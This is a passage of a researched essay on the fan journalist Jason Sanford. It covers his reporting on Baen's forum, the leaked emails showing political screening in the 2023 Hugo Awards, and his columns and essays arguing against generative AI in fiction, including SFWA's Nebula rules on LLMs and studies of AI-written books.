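Sanford soon reported death threats. File 770's *Baen Strikes Back; Sanford Under Growing Storm of Harassment* noted that a commenter on Correia's blog claimed to be calling Sanford's boss. Sanford made his social media accounts private for a few days. He denied coordinating an attack on Baen and said that only a couple of people who had given him feedback knew the report was coming. The harassment was still going on a month later.

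Weisskopf was due to be a guest of honour at that year's Worldcon, DisCon III, in Washington, DC. On 19 February, four days after the report, the convention removed her. In a statement that File 770 printed in full, the convention condemned the forum's "violent and hostile content" and acknowledged that no Worldcon had removed a guest of honour before. Weisskopf strongly disagreed with the decision but accepted it.

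Jim Minz, a Baen employee, responded with a mock proposal to ban everyone who used Patreon, since Patreon had hosted followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The comparison is imperfect because, as another commenter told him, a writer on Patreon is comparable to a Baen author, and DisCon III had taken no action against Baen authors. Weisskopf, by contrast, ran the company that owned the forum.

The forum eventually reopened. In August 2022, File 770's *Pixel Scroll 8/16/22 Faraway Pixels With Strange-Sounding Scrolls* (2022) relayed a complaint that forum users were discussing how to shoot someone in body armour in a thread about the judge who had approved the search of Trump's home.

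### The 2023 Hugo emails

Sanford had much better evidence for his report on the 2023 Hugo Awards, which were presented at that year's Worldcon in Chengdu, China. The nomination statistics, released on 20 January 2024, showed that the administrators had ruled several popular nominees "not eligible" without explaining why. These included R. F. Kuang's novel *Babel*, an episode of the television series *The Sandman*, the fan writer Paul Weimer, and Xiran Jay Zhao, a contender for the best new writer award.

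Diane Lacey, one of the administrators, decided to explain what she knew. On 3 February Chris M. Barkley received printed copies of her emails at a convention. He read them the next evening, found that the administrators had researched him and Sanford as well, and asked Sanford to help. Barkley and Sanford published their findings in *The 2023 Hugo Awards* on 14 February. Sanford wrote most of the joint narrative. They also released the emails, after removing personal addresses and the name of one administrator who had received messages but never replied.

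In the key email, sent on 5 June 2023, head administrator Dave McCarty told his English-speaking colleagues that besides the usual technical checks they must highlight "anything of a sensitive political nature", such as a focus on China, Taiwan or Tibet. The team could then decide whether a work was "safe to put" on the ballot, or whether the law required "an administrative decision". Kat Jones, who was helping with the research, asked for a list of topics. The best guidance McCarty could give was to look for mentions of Hong Kong, Taiwan and Tibet, and "negatives of China". He promised to ask the Chinese committee members for something better.

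The research was rather poor. Jones flagged two novels she hadn't read. Her notes on Weimer included a trip to Tibet, but he had never been there and had actually visited Nepal. Nor did a flag reliably lead to removal:

| Nominee | Concern raised in the emails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Babel* | Much of it about China | Ruled ineligible, with 810 nominations |
| *The Daughter of Doctor Moreau* | Workers brought from China | On the ballot |
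| Paul Weimer | Supposed Tibet trip, comments on Hong Kong | Ruled ineligible |
| Xiran Jay Zhao | Possible political issues | Ruled ineligible |
| Naseem Jamnia | Possible political issues | On the ballot |
| Barkley and Sanford | Possible political issues | On the ballot |
| *The Sandman* episode | None in the files | Ruled ineligible |

The emails show that Western administrators screened nominees for politics, but not who made the final choices. On 7 June McCarty wrote that the convention's chairs and the administrators would review the flagged items, and Lacey said in an interview that the decisions were "above our heads". Chinese officials didn't necessarily make them, since one of the three chairs, Ben Yalow, was American. Politics is by far the most likely reason for removing Kuang, Weimer and Zhao, but this is an inference, and the files contain no evidence of why *The Sandman* was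 removed.

The emails also contain no order from the Chinese authorities, as Barkley and Sanford acknowledged. The nearest thing to one was a post, reportedly from a Sichuan government website, which described three groups checking 1,512 works connected with the convention and making proposals about 12 with LGBT themes. The post had since been deleted, and the two reporters couldn't authenticate it. Lacey guessed that business interests were behind the removals, but admitted she didn't know. McCarty told Barkley that the government was involved only in the sense that it makes the laws. This sounds like self-censorship, which fits the emails well, though they can't rule out instructions given in person or in Chinese. None of the team's Chinese members received any of the messages.

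This time Sanford and his co-author asked the people involved for their side. McCarty insisted that every decision was correct and within the administrators' rights. Jones warned that the leaked files might be incomplete or altered, but confirmed that she had done the research. She said she had found the instructions vague, raised concerns, and stopped after the first round. Her reply is strong evidence that the emails are basically genuine. Chinese fans didn't respond in time, so the report includes little from the people who risked the most by speaking.

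Both reporters had a stake in the story. They had both been finalists for Best Fan Writer, the category from which Weimer was excluded, and Barkley had won it. They disclosed this, and they published the emails so readers could judge the evidence for themselves. They were perhaps too kind to their source. Barkley called Lacey "the hero of this story", though she was the one who had raised concerns about Zhao.

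The outcry over the statistics led to the first official censures and a resignation before the report appeared. At the end of January 2024, Worldcon Intellectual Property, which holds the Hugo trademarks, censured McCarty, Yalow and another of the convention's chairs, Chen Shi, and McCarty resigned as a director of the non-profit. Jones, who was by then running the 2024 Hugos for the Glasgow Worldcon, resigned the day after the report appeared, and Glasgow promised to publish its reasons for any disqualifications.

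## Columns and essays on generative AI

Sanford was again a finalist for Best Fan Writer at the 2024 Worldcon in Glasgow. Finalists can supply samples of their work for the voter packet, a bundle of e-books that Worldcon members receive before they vote. Sanford supplied a collection of his 2023 reporting on generative AI, software that produces text or images from patterns learned from existing works. The collection's subtitle is "Creativity in the Age of Machine Learning", according to a bibliographic record, Author Wars' *Introduction (Genre Grapevine's 2023 AI Coverage)*.

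Sanford reports on AI and also argues against using it to write fiction, sometimes in the same column. It helps to judge the reporting and the arguments separately, because he can report events accurately and still misinterpret them.

### The submissions flood

The genre's trouble with AI began as a spam problem. *Clarkesworld*, whose editor Neil Clarke had earlier talked to Sanford about magazine finances, normally received about 1,100 stories a month. In February 2023 it received more than 500 additional stories generated with large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT. Clarke closed submissions on 20 February and admitted that he had no solution. Two days later, *'Out-of-hand' flood of ChatGPT-like A.I.-generated stories* (Prakash, 2023) explained the closure in *Fortune*.

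Sheila Williams, the editor of *Asimov's*, had also expected the rise in submissions. In her editorial *CHAT GPT and Me* (2024), she counted 712 submissions in December 2022 and 899 in January 2023, and the monthly figure later reached 1,088. Clarke reopened submissions in mid-March with a filter that moves suspicious stories to the end of the queue. He still reads them because the filter makes mistakes.

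The novelist Sue Burke (2024) interviewed Sanford for *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam* in the *Chicago Review of Books*. He said that online videos and tutorials promoted sending ChatGPT stories to magazines as a way to make money, and Clarke gave her much the same account. *Clarkesworld* pays 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story earns $600. That looks like good money for a few minutes' work to anyone who doesn't know how hard it is to sell a story. Clarke thought the people making the videos knew the scheme didn't work and just wanted views, or customers for their courses.

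Many literary magazines charge about $3 per submission and a few accept only paper, so they had mostly escaped the flood of AI-generated submissions. Sanford opposed both policies, arguing that they would exclude writers from developing countries, writers with low incomes and some disabled writers. But keeping submissions free and online takes up editors' time, and several of the editors he had interviewed about magazine finances already worked unpaid.

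The choice has since become harder. In SFWA's open letter *Our Heads Are Better Than AI* (July 2026), the association's president, Kate Ristau, described scammers who use a credit from one publication to get into the next. They had fooled SFWA's own online magazine, *Planetside*, which took the work down. Ristau opposed blacklisting writers by region, which was presumably being discussed, so Sanford had good reason to worry about who gets shut out.

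Sanford's largest claim to Burke was that AI companies had trained their programs on stolen work, and that if courts allowed this, future stories would "increasingly reflect the priorities of the people who control those corporations." It's too early to check that prediction. Sanford treats training and piracy as one issue, but a court has since ruled on them separately. According to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the AI company Anthropic could legally digitise printed books and train on them, but that downloading pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion for the piracy in a preliminary settlement. Under the ruling, a company that buys a book can still train on it without the writer's consent.

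### The Nebula rules of 19 December 2025

SFWA changed its Nebula rules on LLMs twice in one day, while members were already sending in nominations. In the first announcement, *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (SFWA, 2025), vice president Anthony Eichenlaub summed up much of the thinking behind that year's revisions as "Trust the voters." The board would ask finalists whether they had used an LLM, and voters could decide whether they minded. A few hours later, in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards*, Ristau (2025) announced that the board had voted twice more and taken that decision away from voters.

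| What the LLM did | First rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole work | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Wrote part of it | Eligible, with disclosure to voters | Ineligible |
| Played any other part in the writing | Eligible, with disclosure to voters | Ineligible, and the author must disclose it |

Sanford (2025) published the column *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* between the two announcements. Its reporting is solid. He quoted the new rules exactly, and when they changed, he kept the outdated column, added a note at the top, and printed SFWA's whole letter below it. The rest of the column is a protest, with one sentence entirely in capital letters.

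His first objection was that an LLM-assisted story on the ballot takes a place from a story that a person wrote unaided. Labelling it for voters wouldn't help, since being a finalist is already an honour. But every finalist takes a place from another story, so this is unfair only if the assisted story shouldn't have been eligible, which is the point in dispute. A better objection is that SFWA was relying on voters' judgment, but authors would have disclosed their LLM use only on accepting a nomination, so members would have chosen the finalists without knowing about it.

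Sanford's second objection was that the word "wholly" would let someone have an LLM produce an entire story, change a few words, and enter it as partly human work. He was right, because the rule set no minimum for the human share. The amended rule formally closes this loophole, but it still relies on authors to disclose their use of LLMs.

He then weakened his case by saying he didn't expect any LLM story to reach the ballot, because "The programs aren't that good at true creation." If so, no human writer would have lost a place. His remaining worry, that SFWA was making LLM use respectable, is reasonable but harder to demonstrate.

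Sanford predicted that angry members would make SFWA back down quickly, and it did so a few minutes after he posted. His column can't have caused the reversal, since members had been complaining for hours and the board needed time for two votes. Gizmodo's headline, *Nebula Awards Yelled at Until They Completely Ban Use of AI*, describes the day fairly accurately. Sanford also guaranteed that most members didn't want the original rule. The quick reversal is consistent with his claim, but it reflects the members who wrote in. The survey SFWA opened on 22 December, the day it apologised, can't settle the question either, because anyone could answer it.

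Sanford told readers that he was reconsidering his own membership, so they knew he had a stake. He didn't mention that his novella *We Who Hunt Alexanders* had come out that year and was presumably eligible under the same rules.

### Enforcement and the witch hunt

A strict ban raises the question of how to catch writers who break it. Sanford warned against "a witch hunt against writers", with people picking through every story for the slightest trace of an LLM. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman (2025) quoted the warning and was not optimistic. Friedman called rules like SFWA's "punitive transparency" because they encourage writers to lie if they think nobody can detect what they did. Kevin McLaughlin, president of the novelists' organisation NINC, called the rule "purely performative", arguing that authors who had hidden their AI use from a publisher were unlikely to admit it to SFWA.

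Erin Underwood criticized the rule on different grounds in an open letter on File 770. She argued that some uses of AI should disqualify a work and others "should have no bearing", but that the rule treats them all alike. The letter drew nearly 150 comments within days and a long rebuttal on the novelist Chuck Wendig's blog, Terribleminds (2025). The rebuttal called the letter "goalpost-shifting" and pointed to Underwood's disclosure that she had dictated it with speech-to-text software and then used generative AI "to clean up grammar and structure."

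SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) acknowledged that by January members were asking for help with their nominations, and SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) offered guidance in February. The guidance allows authors to use spellcheckers, rule-based editing software, database searches and most accessibility tools, but not to have an LLM draft any language, change its tone or style, or rewrite passages for consistency. Underwood's method would probably have disqualified a short story. Still, she got part of what she wanted, because the guidance classifies tools by what they do to the text.

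SFWA's two lists of examples leave a large gap. Neither includes brainstorming, but a writer who discusses plot ideas with a chatbot and then writes every word alone has used an LLM "during the writing process", which the rule forbids. On the first day, a commenter under Sanford's column asked whether using Google would count, now that Google uses an LLM in its search results.

On enforcement, SFWA decided to accept authors' "good faith statements". This is about the only policy that fits both of Sanford's demands, a total ban and no witch hunt, but it relies on authors to admit using AI, so it will mostly catch the honest ones. Pressure to search for those who hide it has grown. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an analysis flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. *StoryScope* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind for a commercially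 published novel. That August, Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) reported that the slightest hint of AI could wreck a career and that the accused had no way to clear their name. Detection software can't reliably clear them, since its accuracy "varies sharply with how the text was produced", according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in online reviews.

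### "Why I Don't Write with Generative AI"

Earlier in 2025, Sanford had set out his personal reasons for avoiding the technology in an essay, *Why I Don't Write with Generative AI*. It appeared on Apex's website in the month that Apex published *We Who Hunt Alexanders*. He first sets aside the companies that pirated writers' work, including his novel *Plague Birds*, the absence of "true intelligence" in their systems, and the jobs those systems may destroy. He then asks the reader to imagine a world without the piracy or the threat to jobs, and says he still wouldn't write his stories with AI. His argument is more durable than most complaints about AI because it would still hold if a company licensed every book it trained on.

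Those opening lines also cover most of his worries about AI. In the interview with Burke, the Nebula column and the essay, he discusses authorship, consent, work and corporate power, but not whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. He comes closest when he says these programs "might upend the world", but his example is jobs. He sees no real intelligence in AI, so he probably has less reason to fear that it could outwit people.

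Sanford thinks the best stories connect people with one another. A writer who asks an AI for help gets a prediction, based on millions of earlier stories, of which words, characters or plot points should come next, and he thinks such predictions can only give averages. Choosing the best of several hundred suggestions doesn't help, because the writer still hasn't explored anything within themselves. The result is an "'eh, it was okay' story", which he compares to asking a passing stranger "How are you?" when neither person wants a true answer.

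One claim here is that stories written with AI are mediocre, which can be tested against evidence. The other is about the purpose of writing and doesn't depend on how good the stories are.

The claim about quality doesn't follow from the fact that LLMs work by prediction, because predicting the next word is different from averaging all earlier stories. The most likely continuation of a strange and well-written opening is more strange, good writing, provided the program is good enough to produce it. The quality therefore depends on the program, and programs keep changing. In 2024 Williams told Burke that every AI submission to *Asimov's* had been dreadful, with no originality and hardly any plot. But Williams could only judge those recognisable as AI. By July 2026 machine-written work had got past editors at several publications, and Apex, Sanford's own publisher, was among those withdrawing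 pieces. Some editors may have trusted the writers' earlier credits too much, but they had accepted the work. Sanford's confidence about the Nebula ballot looks less justified than it did in December.

The largest body of evidence concerns the book market. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through Pangram, an AI detector with a reported false-positive rate of 0.04%, and matched the results to Amazon sales. Most of the genre fiction was romance, and only about 3% of the sample was science fiction. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

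Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the sample but earned only 11.3% of the revenue in their launch periods. They made up only 10% of the top 5% of books by sales. Books with no AI text were 62.9% of the sample and earned 72.5% of the revenue. So the typical AI book sells poorly, which is roughly what Sanford would expect. But the heavily AI-written group's share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and its highest-earning title took in $643,000 from 80,431 copies.

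Sales depend on price, marketing and much else, so they're a weak guide to quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured something closer to originality, the share of each book made up of rare phrases, five words or longer, that already existed in a handful of other books but nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. The average was 41.6% for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2% for self-published bestsellers with none, and 19.1% for novels that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes. The AI bestsellers were therefore much closer to the human ones than either group was to the prize novels. This kind of overlap isn't the same as bad writing, but if Sanford's complaint is about second-hand language, it applies nearly as well to many popular books that people wrote by themselves.

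Studies of readers' ratings have had mixed results. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, whose work Chakrabarty and colleagues build on, found that books flagged as AI from short previews got lower ratings than human ones. In a 2024 study cited in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that readers couldn't distinguish AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably, though a poem is a much shorter test than a novel.

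Sanford's word "averages" may be more accurate as a claim about sameness. *StoryScope* compared human fiction with 51,336 AI-generated narratives and could tell them apart by their storytelling choices alone. Its detector kept more than 97% of the performance of one that also used surface style. AI stories evidently share patterns in their storytelling, not just in their word choice. But any of these patterns can work well in a single story, and a reader would need to read many such stories to get tired of it.

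Chakrabarty and colleagues have stronger evidence for the worry about work that Sanford set aside. Between the books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, revenue per title fell in seven of eight genre groups, even among books with no AI text. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it rose by 35% and where AI had arrived last and was least common. Science fiction was among the seven, and Sanford writes in both groups. Heavily AI-written books were climbing the science fiction sales rankings especially fast, and a bestseller list has a limited number of places. Genres differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the losses, but it fits his objection to the first Nebula rule.

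Sanford describes writing as the hard work of turning a lifetime of observation into something that resonates with other people, and he thinks handing that work to AI defeats the purpose. Sales figures can't settle whether he is right. The Chicago author Keir Graff told Burke something similar. Even if AI helped him write a better story, Graff wondered whether he would have become more creative or "just more adept at using a tool", a question that better software doesn't answer.

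Sanford's argument is hard to dispute as an account of why he writes, which is all his title promises. It is weaker when he speaks for readers. A reader who wept over a novel was still moved by it, even if a program turns out to have drafted it. Many people would feel cheated, though, which suggests they did want a person to have written it. His argument also allows for degrees. A writer who drafts a whole story and has a program fix the commas has done nearly everything Sanford values, while one who picks a plot from several hundred suggestions has done much less. Sanford's reasoning therefore supports Underwood's view that some uses of AI matter far more than others.
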